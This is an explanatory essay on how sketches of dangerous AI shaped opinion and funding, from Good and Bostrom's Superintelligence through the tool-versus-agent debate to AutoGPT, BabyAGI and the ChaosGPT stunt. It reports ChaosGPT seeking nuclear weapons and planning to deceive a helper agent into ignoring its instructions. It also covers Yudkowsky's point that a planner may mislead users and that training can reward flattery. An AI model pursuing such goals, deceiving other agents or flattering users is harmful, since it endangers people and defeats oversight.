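# How Architectural Sketches of Dangerous AI Have Moved Expert and Public Opinion

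## What an architectural sketch is and how its effects are traced

An architectural sketch of dangerous AI is a published account of how someone could build a harmful or uncontrolled AI system, often from existing parts. Philosophers, forum writers, hobby programmers and security researchers have all produced them. Some sketches are one-paragraph descriptions of an imaginary machine with a badly chosen goal, while others are programs that anyone can download and run. Many authors intend their sketches as warnings, because a reader who sees how the pieces fit together may take the danger more seriously or start work on a defence sooner. A sketch may also help someone build the system, which makes it a possible information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information.

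Both of these claims are about influence, which is hard to establish. Opinion about AI shifted between 2012 and 2026 for many reasons, including that the systems got better. Anyone who credits a sketch with changing minds needs to know what it contained, what it could have changed, and what else was happening at the time. Many sketches from 2023 onwards share one design, a language model running in a loop, and their effects are hard to judge without some idea of how that design works.

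### Language models, agents and scaffolds

A language model is an AI system trained to continue text. A user or a program sends it a prompt, and the model produces a continuation, one small piece at a time. With suitable training, it can answer questions, summarise documents or write working code this way. On its own, the model does nothing else. *Phronix* (2026), a paper on how agents learn, describes a model as "stateless and stochastic", meaning that it keeps nothing between calls and samples a new answer each time, based only on what the caller has put back into a prompt of limited length.

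An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing actions and reacting to their results. People disagreed for years about what the word meant. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) recalled collecting 211 definitions on Twitter before settling on a short one: an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool is a function, such as a web search or a command on a computer, that outside software can run when the model's output requests it. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for programmers from December 2024, separates agents from "workflows", in which a programmer fixes the order of the steps in advance. In an agent, the model's output determines what happens next. Much of the safety interest comes from that difference, since nobody has written down or checked the sequence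 of actions beforehand.

The scaffold is the ordinary software around the model that runs it in a loop and gives it memory and tools. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides this software into a "harness", which runs the loop, and a "scaffold", which supplies tools and memory, but "scaffold" commonly covers both. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) lists five standard parts. Three are sentences added to the prompt, which tell the model to break the task into sub-goals, reason in steps, and assess itself after each step. The other two are an interface for calling tools and a working memory.

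### One trip through the loop

Planning a holiday illustrates the whole mechanism. *COMPASS* (2025) tests agents on travel problems, including a request for the cheapest flight and hotel for one person going from New York's JFK airport to Yellowstone National Park. The trip lasts five days and four nights and must cost at most $2,200 in total. An agent could handle the request as follows (the fare is invented).

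1. The user types the goal. The scaffold places it in a prompt, along with standing instructions and a list of the available tools. Each tool comes with a description of the inputs it needs: for a flight search, an origin, a destination and a date.
2. The scaffold sends the prompt to the model, and the model's output sets out a plan: compare several departure dates, then look for hotels, then add up the cost.
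3. The same output contains a request for an action, in a fixed format that software can read: search for flights from JFK on a certain Tuesday. The model has no connection to any airline. The scaffold reads the request, checks that the agent has permission, and runs the search.
4. The search tool returns a result as text, say a return fare of $640.
5. The scaffold adds the request and the result to the end of the prompt. This growing record is the agent's short-term memory.
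6. The scaffold sends the longer prompt back to the model. The record now shows that $1,560 of the budget remains, so the next output may request hotels below that price. The cycle repeats until the model produces a plain message to the user instead of another tool request.

Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) describes the same cycle at the core of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The cycle has limits that matter for longer and more harmful tasks. Every model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call, and an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls can fill it. Codex then replaces the record with a shorter substitute and continues. For memory that outlasts a single task, Willison suggests more tools, which could be as simple as one that saves notes to a file and another that reads them.

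Mistakes also compound, so a wrong date in the flight search leads to a hotel booked for the wrong night. Anthropic warns of this and notes that programmers often cap the number of cycles. The travel agent in *HiMAP-Travel* (2026) is limited to 15 tool calls for each day of the trip, and a ledger outside the model rejects any booking that would exceed the budget.

The loop is not specific to travel. With a different goal and a tool that runs commands on a computer, it becomes a programming agent or, in principle, a hacking agent. *ReAct* had already publicly described the alternation of written reasoning and action in October 2022, and its formal statement of the idea takes one line. If *A* is the set of actions open to an agent and *L* is the set of everything it could write, the enlarged set of actions is *A* ∪ *L*, so writing down a thought becomes another action. The core of *mini-swe-agent*,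 a working agent that fixes software bugs, is about 100 lines of code, with roughly 100 more for supporting parts. With Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that newer ones have since overtaken, it solved 74% of the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

A short scaffold can do this because most of the competence comes from the model. Reid and colleagues call the surrounding software necessary but not sufficient, and attribute much of the recent progress to companies training their models specifically to plan and use tools. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between models fairly cleanly, using trip planning. It ran 15 agents, each with a different model in a fixed scaffold, on 533 solvable travel requests, and counted a plan as a success only if it was right in every respect. The best model, GPT-5.6, succeeded on 46.2% of the requests, the median model on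 6.6% and the worst on none. GPT-5.6 failed mainly on needs that the traveller had implied but not stated.

The scaffold still matters. *HiMAP-Travel* held the model, tools and training constant, changed only how the software divided up the work, and beat the older arrangement by 8.67 percentage points. That gain is real but small compared with the spread between models in Qi and colleagues' results. So a sketch may be harmless on release because its scaffold fails, then become dangerous a year later when somebody connects the same code to a better model.

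### Four degrees of completeness

Sketches differ in how much of the dangerous system they supply. A thought experiment gives only a goal and a consequence. In the paperclip maximizer, which LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* traces to the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2003, a very powerful AI told to make as many paperclips as possible uses up the resources that people need to survive. A described design names the parts and how they connect but leaves the building to the reader. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, a forum post from the spring of 2023, explains how a loop around a language model could split a goal into subtasks and check its own progress. Working code supplies the parts already connected. One example is AutoGPT, a program from the same spring, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* explained that its user gives it only a high-level goal. A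 dated scenario, such as *AI 2027*, published in 2025, tells a story with dated events and is written to be judged as a forecast.

For a would-be builder, each degree is roughly more useful than the one before, up to working code. The paperclip story is no help, a described design saves some thought, and code saves nearly all the work except the model. A dated scenario breaks this pattern, so the degrees don't become steadily more dangerous and more persuasive. It may contain less usable engineering than a forum post, but it adds a sequence of events that a reader can picture and later check against the world.

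More concrete sketches aren't always more persuasive either. Once a sketch is implemented in code, people can watch it fail, whereas a thought experiment has nothing to run. A sceptic who watches an agent repeat the same steps without making progress learns something that no essay could have shown, though the lesson may not hold for the next model.

### What a sketch can change

Four outcomes are worth keeping apart, because the evidence for each looks different.

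A timeline is a person's estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Showing that a sketch changed someone's timeline requires at least two dated estimates from that person about the same ability, one from before the sketch was published and one from after. People often redefine the ability between the two estimates, which invalidates the comparison.

Funding is easier to trace, since grants and budgets have dates and amounts. The same exciting demonstration of an agent may bring money both to start-ups that want to build a better one and to researchers who want to restrain it.

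Safety priorities are the problems that researchers, companies and governments choose to work on first. Evidence that a sketch has changed them comes from research agendas, policy documents and the lists of tests that companies run before a release. A new test on such a list is stronger evidence than a speech, because staff had to spend time on it.

Opinion polls measure public concern, ideally by repeating the same question over several years. Press coverage and download counts are easier to find, but they measure attention, and many people follow topics that do not worry them.

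These outcomes can change independently. Someone who watches a crude agent clumsily pursue a sinister goal may become more afraid of what people will try to do with AI but also more confident that the ability to do it is far off.

### Telling influence from coincidence

Four questions help separate a sketch's effect from other influences: whether people named the sketch as their reason, whether the change came after the sketch, whether something else could have caused the change, and whether people would have built or believed the same thing anyway.

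People's own statements are the most direct evidence of a sketch's effect, especially when the speaker controlled a budget or a research plan and wrote at the time. *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* credits ChaosGPT, a copy of AutoGPT with instructions to destroy humanity, with giving its writer a "very first visceral fear" of AI. A commenter under the same post wrote that the AutoGPT experiments had made them less worried, because the planning was so poor. Both statements are good evidence that the program affected somebody, but in opposite directions, so counting the people who mention a sketch does not show the direction of its effect. Such statements also come from a skewed sample, since readers who felt nothing seldom say so.

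Timing is easier to check but is much weaker evidence. Suppose a blogger publishes a design for a self-copying agent on 3 May, and on 10 June a foundation announces $5 million for research on detecting such agents. If the foundation's board approved the money in February and then spent four months on contracts, the blogger had no effect on the decision. Dates can only rule out influence, which they do when the change came before the sketch.

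If the board had voted on 20 May instead, the blog post could have caused the result, but so could anything else that reached the board members that month, such as a new model, a newspaper series or a worried colleague. Real cases have the same ambiguity. The issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter that introduced readers to AutoGPT also listed recent coverage of AI safety arguments in the *New York Times*, *Time*, the *Financial Times* and other outlets, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only weeks before. Any of these could have caused a rise in public worry that spring. Separating their effects requires a comparison, for instance between people who saw the sketch and similar people who did not, and for most sketches nobody made one.

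The hardest question is whether the same thing would have happened without the sketch, because nobody can observe a world in which it never appeared. The best available clue is whether others had the same idea independently. *ReAct* described a language model in a loop about half a year before AutoGPT came out, which counts against crediting AutoGPT with the idea. Another clue is how easy the thing was to build. According to *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, the first version of BabyAGI, a similar program, took about three days to make, with GPT-4 writing the code. If one person can build something in three days from parts that thousands of people have, someone else would probably have built it soon.

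A sketch can have an effect even if someone else would soon have come up with the same idea, as is often the case. If publication brings a more capable system forward by three months, that is a capability speed-up, even though the system would have been built anyway. The same sketch can also bring a safeguard forward, which adds to preparedness, meaning the tests, protections, research, rules and funding in place before a dangerous ability arrives.

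## Tool AI, agent AI and Bostrom's Superintelligence, 2012–2016

The oldest sketch behind this case is a few sentences in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He then reasoned as follows.

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
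2. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than any person could.
3. Those machines could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the idea, David Chalmers credits Good with the basic argument. Good was keen for the singularity to happen. He wrote that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", provided that the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. He also guessed, fairly accurately, that it would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry".

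The third step assumes that the gains do not shrink, which the definition doesn't guarantee. Suppose the first machine improves on human designers by 10 points on some scale of design ability, and each later generation gains 80% as much as the one before. The gains are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, which never add up to more than 10 / (1 − 0.8) = 50 points. If each generation instead gains 120% as much as the last, the total has no ceiling. The speed of the explosion also depends on how long each generation takes, and new chips and experiments take time however clever the designer is.

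Language-model agents have confirmed part of Good's second step by writing working software for other AI systems, as GPT-4 did for BabyAGI. But a new scaffold doesn't change the model inside it, so BabyAGI is no evidence about whether the gains grow or shrink.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

Good's argument covers the machine's ability but not how the machine would use it. The Singularity Institute, a small research charity in California that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expected the machine to act on the world in pursuit of a goal. The institute argued that the machine would in effect wipe out humanity unless its builders chose that goal with great care.

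Holden Karnofsky, who co-ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, disagreed. Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained at length why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. One of his main objections was that it had overlooked a safer kind of AI. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky called software of this kind a tool. He defined tools and agents by two instructions, of which they share the first:

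1. Calculate which action *A* would maximise a parameter *P*, given a fixed set of data *D*.
2. A tool then shows the user *A*, its likely consequences and some alternatives. An agent carries out *A*.

Programmers can separate the calculation from the action in almost all existing software, and Karnofsky expected that they could do the same with very advanced AI. A tool would have no reason to trick anyone, since nothing in its instructions tells it to make sure the action happens. He thought people could even use a powerful tool to work out how to build a safe agent. If an agent were built without that help, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, even if its designers had done their best to give it a "Friendly" goal. He concluded that if the institute's work affected the risk of extinction at all, it would increase that risk.

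Karnofsky answered several objections he had already heard. Some people claimed that AI would become an agent by rewriting its own code. He replied that a tool could go through a fixed number of rounds of improvement and come out as a better tool. Others told him that people would build agents anyway, to gain power before their rivals did. He wrote that anyone that reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendly goals, so the remedy was security against such people.

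Karnofsky was right that calculating and acting would be separable steps. In a language-model agent, the model does the calculating and the scaffold does the acting. But his argument also required that people mostly leave out the second step, and they did not. A scaffold is short and easy to write, and hobbyists added one with AutoGPT in 2023. He had pictured the person who adds the second step as greedy for power, but people also added it just to get errands done.

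### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, answered the same year in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He allowed that a tool might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that it was so obvious that the institute had been negligent in not discussing it, or that it would be simple to make safe.

A program built to "show the user a plan" needs an exact criterion for choosing what to show, and two possible criteria both make the user part of what the program optimises. The first is that the user ends up with accurate beliefs about what will happen. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and close, and the patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction true and ends the disease at no cost. The second criterion is a good outcome, in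 which case the system may tell the user something false because believing it would lead to a better result.

Yudkowsky also doubted that users could check the advice. If a system proposes a DNA sequence whose protein will cure cancer, nobody can confirm by reading the sequence that the protein will fold as predicted. Finding good plans is also hard, even when scoring them is easy. Anyone can count the moves in a solution to a Rubik's Cube, but finding a method that solves every position in at most 20 moves took about 30 years of mathematics and programming. A planner that beat people at such problems would have to invent new methods and write its own code, which requires far more than displaying a route.

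His last objection was that most ordinary software acts without a person's approval. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix automatically. People notice the programs that give advice because those are the ones they look at.

This last point has held up best. The travel agent in the first section runs one search after another, and few travellers would want to approve each one. The argument about criteria fits language models less well, since a model trained only to continue text does not choose words for their effect on a reader. But companies then train their models on people's ratings of the answers, and flattery can earn a high rating. This brings back a mild form of Yudkowsky's problem, through training rather than an explicit instruction.

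### Branwen's argument from usefulness

In 2016 the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued against tools mainly on economic grounds, in the essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. An agent doesn't have to wait for a person, so it is faster and cheaper than a tool that does. In high-frequency trading, a firm whose staff approved every order would lose to one whose program placed orders by itself. Competition would therefore push people towards agents even if everyone agreed that tools were safer.

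Branwen added that agents would be better at thinking. A system that can choose which data to learn from, which calculation to run next and when to stop will get more out of the same computer than one that processes whatever it receives. Those choices are actions, so if Branwen is right, calculating and acting are hard to separate even in a system that performs only the first of Karnofsky's two steps.

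The economic half of the argument holds only if human approval costs more than the mistakes it prevents. That is often true in programming, where an agent can run the code to test whether it works. It is less true of holiday planning. The best model in Qi and colleagues' trip-planning tests failed on more than half of the requests, so a traveller has good reason to check the plan before paying.

The half of Branwen's argument about thinking has a mixed record. The strongest general systems of the early 2020s learned mainly by predicting a fixed body of text, without taking any actions, which one would not expect from the argument. The later training in tool use, which Reid and colleagues credit with much of the recent progress, fits the argument better.

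None of the three foresaw how easily one system could be both a tool and an agent. The same scaffold can ask for permission before every action, only before payments, or never, and the user can switch between these options in a moment. Karnofsky's distinction now describes a setting, so it is useful for limiting an agent's actions but a poor guide to what people will build.

### How Karnofsky changed his mind

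Karnofsky had already given up most of his position by the time Branwen wrote. His own explanation begins with *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014 by Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher behind the paperclip maximizer. Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people could have almost any goal, that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and resist interference, and that people would have to work out how to control it before building it. He relied mostly on thought experiments, with some discussion of possible designs. In one chapter he discussed tool AI and warned that software searching widely for a plan may find one that its user never intended.

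Karnofsky summarized his change of view in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), published together with a longer personal document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. He recalled being puzzled in 2012 that so few AI experts shared MIRI's worries. He suspected that they had good counterarguments they weren't bothering to state, and his best guess was that these involved the distinction between tools and agents.

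Karnofsky's "most dramatic update" on this question came from the publication of *Superintelligence* and the reaction to it. He had skimmed the book before it came out and found its message very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it. Instead it drew much favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a mainstream AI researcher, agreed that aligning machines' goals with human values was a problem. The published criticisms seemed weak to Karnofsky, and he saw no AI researcher make the tool AI argument. Friends in the field gave him the impression that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues.

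The reaction to *Superintelligence* changed Karnofsky's mind more than its arguments, which he had known for years. He had theorized that AI researchers had a rebuttal ready, but none came after the book was published.

This is unusually strong evidence of influence, since Karnofsky helped control a large budget and said himself what had influenced him. But he was looking back two years later and also named other influences, and the book seems to have sped up a change that had already begun. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked on AI and began to suspect that the field had no specific reasons for its lack of interest in the risks. In June 2014, the month before the book appeared, he wrote that his best guess was that action might well be helpful and that he hoped to make AI risk a priority. The Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015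 was "another major update". He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and had come to think it might make agents easier to build than tools. He had been counting on tools to show how they reached their answers, but deep learning, which uses many-layered neural networks, made that extremely hard to see.

During 2015 he also "significantly" changed his mind about how soon AI might transform society, but he did not credit *Superintelligence* with that change. He instead documented the book's effect on his priorities and, through them, on funding.

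That funding came from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell and now operates as Coefficient Giving. In 2015 it decided to add money to a grant programme at the Future of Life Institute. Karnofsky hesitated before going further, because the book's success might have attracted so many other donors that the field no longer needed Open Philanthropy's money, but he decided that it still did. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he announced that Open Philanthropy would make the subject a major priority in 2016 and place a larger "bet" on it than on its other focus areas. Dewey, the programme officer in charge, said in a talk, *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), that the work was taking up a lot of senior staff time. Karnofsky wrote that his own change of view was a major factor in Open Philanthropy's decision to take on the work,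 which connects the book's reception to the funding.

### Musk's gift and the 2015 grants

Most of the money in the Future of Life Institute's programme came from Elon Musk, whose donation has a weaker link to the book. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Five months later he gave the institute $10 million for research on keeping AI beneficial. In the announcement, which Siegel (2015) passed on to robotics researchers in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, Musk said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who had signed an open letter supporting such research. He did not give the book as his reason.

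The public tweet makes it likely that Bostrom's book had some influence on Musk's gift, but it is impossible to say whether he would have given the money without it. The book arguably contributed indirectly by leading to the letter, though Karnofsky, who knew both texts, thought the letter too broad to count as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. Musk also had other sources of concern. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge described him as one of its advisers and noted that the gift followed his attendance at the Puerto Rico conference (CSER 2015).

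According to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*, the institute spread the money over 37 projects, including $136,000 for a study of how to keep AI weapons under meaningful human control. It set aside another $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names the recipients as CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and credits both Musk and Open Philanthropy with the funding. The university expected the grant to make Bostrom's institute the largest in the world working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI, which his book had called for.

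### The founding of OpenAI

Sam Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, also recommended *Superintelligence*, calling it "the best thing I've seen on this topic" in his early 2015 blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1*. He described superhuman machine intelligence as "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In his main scenario, as with the paperclip maximizer, the machine kills people because they are in its way, not out of ill will. In the sequel, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, he argued for regulation and wrote that superhuman AI was probably decades away.

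By the end of that year Altman and Musk had founded a laboratory to build it. They explained their reasoning in emails that a court case later made public, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" under a non-profit.

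A month later he described the mission as creating "the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". Altman had publicly called for rules months earlier, but in the same email he suggested waiting until the project was under way to release a letter on regulation that the two men had been planning.

Neither of these emails mentions Bostrom, but both the danger of AI and Google's lead mattered to the plan. Google's lead alone would have been a reason to found an ordinary competitor, perhaps without the non-profit or the proposal Altman sent Musk that November to require the board's consent before releasing any technology that might endanger humanity. Without Google's lead and the belief that nobody could stop AI, the danger would have been a reason to regulate AI or leave it alone. *Superintelligence* may have strengthened Altman's belief in the danger, but it cannot explain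 the decision to build AI.

Musk later gave a different account of OpenAI's origin. In April 2026, in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that the laboratory existed because Larry Page, Google's co-founder, had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He was recalling a conversation from 2015 and had a financial interest in presenting OpenAI as a charitable response to danger. He also claimed to have had "extreme concerns about AI for a very long time", according to Daily Sabah's *Elon Musk implies OpenAI was his 'idea' as he stands historic trial*. Emails from the period support him at least on the rivalry. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, was causing him "extreme mental stress". Evidence filed before the trial also dates his bond with Altman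 to their 2015 agreement to build AI more safely than Google and Facebook would (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Semafor reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late, so the verdict did not settle the matter.

The same warning therefore plausibly contributed to both the safety grants and the new laboratory. The evidence is much better for Open Philanthropy's share of the grants than for the laboratory. Good had combined the two responses in 1965, when he wrote that humanity needed the machine to be built early and to be docile. Altman's version was motivated by fear of who would build it first, rather than by Good's hope.

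Some people who took the danger seriously objected. Within a week of OpenAI's launch, the blog Slate Star Codex published *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which attacked the founders' promise to spread AI as widely as possible. It described a world that sends every household instructions for building a nuclear weapon, to prevent any country from monopolising them, and is destroyed within a week. In January 2016 a correspondent whose name is withheld in the court documents sent Musk the post and warned that open-sourcing AI might increase the risk to the world. Musk forwarded the message to his co-founders.

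Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, replied that the post was about a "hard takeoff", meaning a very rapid jump in ability of the kind Good had described. He argued that if this happened, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He wrote that OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that not sharing the science was "totally OK". He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". The emails do not show whether the post changed Sutskever's mind or only prompted him to write down what he already thought.

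Karnofsky's funding and Altman's laboratory came together in 2017, when Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years and Karnofsky joined its board.

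## AutoGPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT, 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022 and GPT-4, a stronger language model, on 14 March 2023. Both needed a person to type each request. By the end of March, two people outside the large AI laboratories had each built a scaffold, a program that sent GPT-4 its next request automatically. About a week later, an anonymous user told one of these programs to destroy humanity.

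### Two programs, two days apart

Yohei Nakajima, a partner at a small investment firm in Seattle, noticed people using ChatGPT as a start-up "co-founder" and wondered whether GPT-4 could run the whole company. Kahn (2023) reports in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?* that Nakajima built a prototype, tweeted about it, and only then realised that it would work better as an agent for general tasks. A friend named it BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence (AGI), a common term for AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. AgentWiki, a reference site for programmers, dates Nakajima's write-up to 28 March.

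BabyAGI keeps a list of tasks and works through it in a cycle, which Belcic and Stryker, in *What is BabyAGI?*, divide into creating, executing and prioritising tasks. If the goal were to organise a street party, one cycle might go like this:

1. The scaffold takes the first task from the list, say "find out which permits we need", and the model writes a result.
2. Another prompt shows the model that result and asks what new tasks follow from it, such as applying to the council.
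3. A last prompt asks the model to put the whole list in order, and the scaffold goes back to the top.

The scaffold also saves each result in a vector database, which finds stored text by similarity of meaning, so that later prompts can include earlier results that seem relevant. Nakajima's first version did nothing outside this cycle. LangChain's *BabyAGI User Guide* describes an agent that can "generate and pretend to execute tasks", so the task of applying to the council would have produced only text.

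Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, uploaded AutoGPT on 30 March to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The user gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. The scaffold let it search the web, use files, keep a long-term memory and start helper agents on GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. By default AutoGPT asked the user to approve each action, but in "continuous mode" it acted without approval. The first agent to become popular therefore already let users choose between the two kinds of system Karnofsky had distinguished, tools and agents.

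Little of this technology was new. Kahn describes programs of this type as connecting GPT-4 to two existing products: LangChain, free software for linking prompts together, and Pinecone, a commercial vector database.

GitHub users can give a project a star, which works like a public bookmark. Changelog Nightly (2023), a newsletter that tracks these counts, listed AutoGPT with 2,104 stars on 2 April and 50,278 on 13 April, a 24-fold rise in 11 days. LangChain, which programmers had been using for months, had 25,746 by then. But a star takes one click, and people gave them freely that spring. The code for Twitter's recommendation algorithm, released in the same week as AutoGPT, had 50,130 stars by 5 April, when AutoGPT had 10,541.

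AutoGPT had 161,310 GitHub stars about a year after its release, according to Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Significant-Gravitas / AutoGPT*, and 187,900 on 1 November 2026, according to Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT*. Most of the attention came in the first year, when the program worked worst.

### What the programs could not do

A reviewer for Tom's Hardware, a computing site, tried both programs that April and could not find "a single practical use case where they do a good job". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, wrote in *On AutoGPT* that the program had accomplished "absolutely nothing", though he allowed that some people found it handy for market research. Will Knight, a reporter at Wired, asked AutoGPT for a public figure's email address and did not get the right one.

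The agents strayed from their goals and got stuck in loops, repeating a subtask because nothing in the prompt showed that they had already done it. They also invented facts, as chatbots did, but an agent then based its next step on the invention. A commenter under *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* had spent a few days with both programs and could not get them to turn a simple list of topics into a series of blog posts. The commenter explained that a person chatting with a model keeps steering it with small corrections, and said they had underestimated how much the results depended on those corrections.

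Failure was also expensive. GPT-4 cost at least $0.03 per 1,000 input tokens and $0.06 per 1,000 output tokens, and 1,000 tokens are about 750 words. Once an agent's prompt had grown to 5,000 tokens, a cycle with a 500-token output cost 5 × $0.03 + 0.5 × $0.06 = $0.18. Two hundred such cycles in continuous mode cost $36, even if the agent only repeated one search. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn that accidental bills were the most immediate risk, but that it was easy to imagine such agents becoming difficult to control.

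### ChaosGPT

Around 5 April an anonymous user gave AutoGPT five goals: to wipe out humanity, rule the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and live forever. The user switched on continuous mode, called the agent ChaosGPT and posted a video of its output. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) describes what happened.

ChaosGPT first planned to find the most destructive weapons available. It ran a Google search, found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and planned a tweet to attract followers interested in such weapons. It then started a GPT-3.5 helper to do more research. The helper replied that it worked only for peace, so ChaosGPT planned to deceive it into ignoring its instructions. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. By the time Vice reported on it, ChaosGPT had gone no further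 than posting two tweets to an account with 19 followers.

ChaosGPT had neither the planning ability nor the means to hurt anyone, but it did offer an answer to the old question of why a machine like the paperclip maximizer would try to kill people. Bostrom's story needs an argument that a harmless goal leads to a harmful plan. With ChaosGPT, someone typed in the harmful goal, apparently for fun, within a week of AutoGPT's release. The Center for AI Safety called this an example of the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each act alone and one bad decision is enough to cause harm. The term usually refers to well-meaning people who misjudge the benefits, but the same reasoning applies to pranksters.

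Readers disagreed about whether the stunt had done any good. One commenter on a post by the alignment researcher Seth Herd wanted the stunt's creator prosecuted. Herd had mixed feelings about that, because he expected the demonstration to do "immense good" for public awareness. Another commenter objected that the sinister goal was a distraction, since a capable agent told to bake cookies would be just as dangerous. Herd agreed that people would learn more from an agent that arrived at murder as a subgoal. He recalled that someone had tried the paperclip goal, and that the agent's output had included a warning about the danger, followed by research into AI alignment. He attributed this to the many pages about paperclips and AI on the internet and to GPT-4's safety training, and worried that it would give people false comfort.

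The video drew more than 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme. At first it had no visible effect on interest in the software. AutoGPT gained 2,334 stars on 5 April and 2,435 on 10 April. Fox News covered ChaosGPT on 10 April, and by 13 April AutoGPT was gaining almost 12,000 stars a day. The coverage may have helped, but by then AutoGPT itself was the main topic of conversation in AI.

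### An idea that several people had

*ReAct*, a research paper published in October 2022, had already described the central mechanism. Its model could, for example, search Wikipedia, read the result and decide what to look up next. BabyAGI differed mainly in keeping an explicit list of tasks instead of choosing each step as it went. By 2 April 2023, Microsoft had published JARVIS, in which a language model uses other AI models as tools. Adept, a start-up founded partly by former OpenAI and Google staff, had raised $415 million to build commercial assistants of this kind.

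The most telling forerunner is a design for such an agent that a researcher writing as Ozyrus worked out in about the spring of 2022. Ozyrus decided not to publish it for fear of "burning timelines", meaning that others would use it to build dangerous AI sooner. *ICA Simulacra* (Ozyrus, 2023) presented the design in early April 2023, with notes listing LangChain and an agent built on it as early examples. The design has an "identity" holding the agent's goals and taboos, a "context" describing its surroundings, and "actions" that outside software detects in the model's output and carries out. Unlike AutoGPT, it would also retrain the model on its own recent experience every few hours, much as people form memories in their sleep.

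By 12 April Ozyrus had dropped his own name for these systems and was calling them AutoGPT agents. His year of silence had probably delayed nothing, because people who had never heard of him built the same thing. Staying silent may still have been sensible in 2022. He was fairly sure that Facebook's AI researchers had already thought of the design, but less sure about other organisations, since as far as he knew nobody at his own had discussed it. An author in that position can't tell whether an idea is rare or others are also keeping quiet about it.

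In a follow-up, Ozyrus proposed a way to measure Good's intelligence explosion. He modelled it on R0 in epidemiology, the number of people each infected person goes on to infect. His version, T0, is an agent's capability after one round of rewriting itself, relative to its capability before. The agent gets better with each round if T0 is above 1 and worse if it is below 1. Above 1, Ozyrus expected T0 itself to keep rising, although he allowed for diminishing returns. He thought the models of 2023 made too many unnoticed mistakes for T0 to exceed 1, but he had no reliable way to measure it.

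### Two forecasts from a crude program

Herd reasoned that if someone could make BabyAGI in three days, improving it should also be easier than people had assumed. Human thinking depends on breaking a problem into parts, checking progress and remembering what happened, and the scaffolds added rough versions of all three to a model that lacked them. He predicted that within a year the internet would be full of bots "thinking" and doing things. He also expected that watching agents think would change public opinion.

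Herd called this terrible news for the speed of AI progress but possibly good news for alignment. A user gives such an agent its goal in English, and the agent plans in English, so people can read what it is trying to do.

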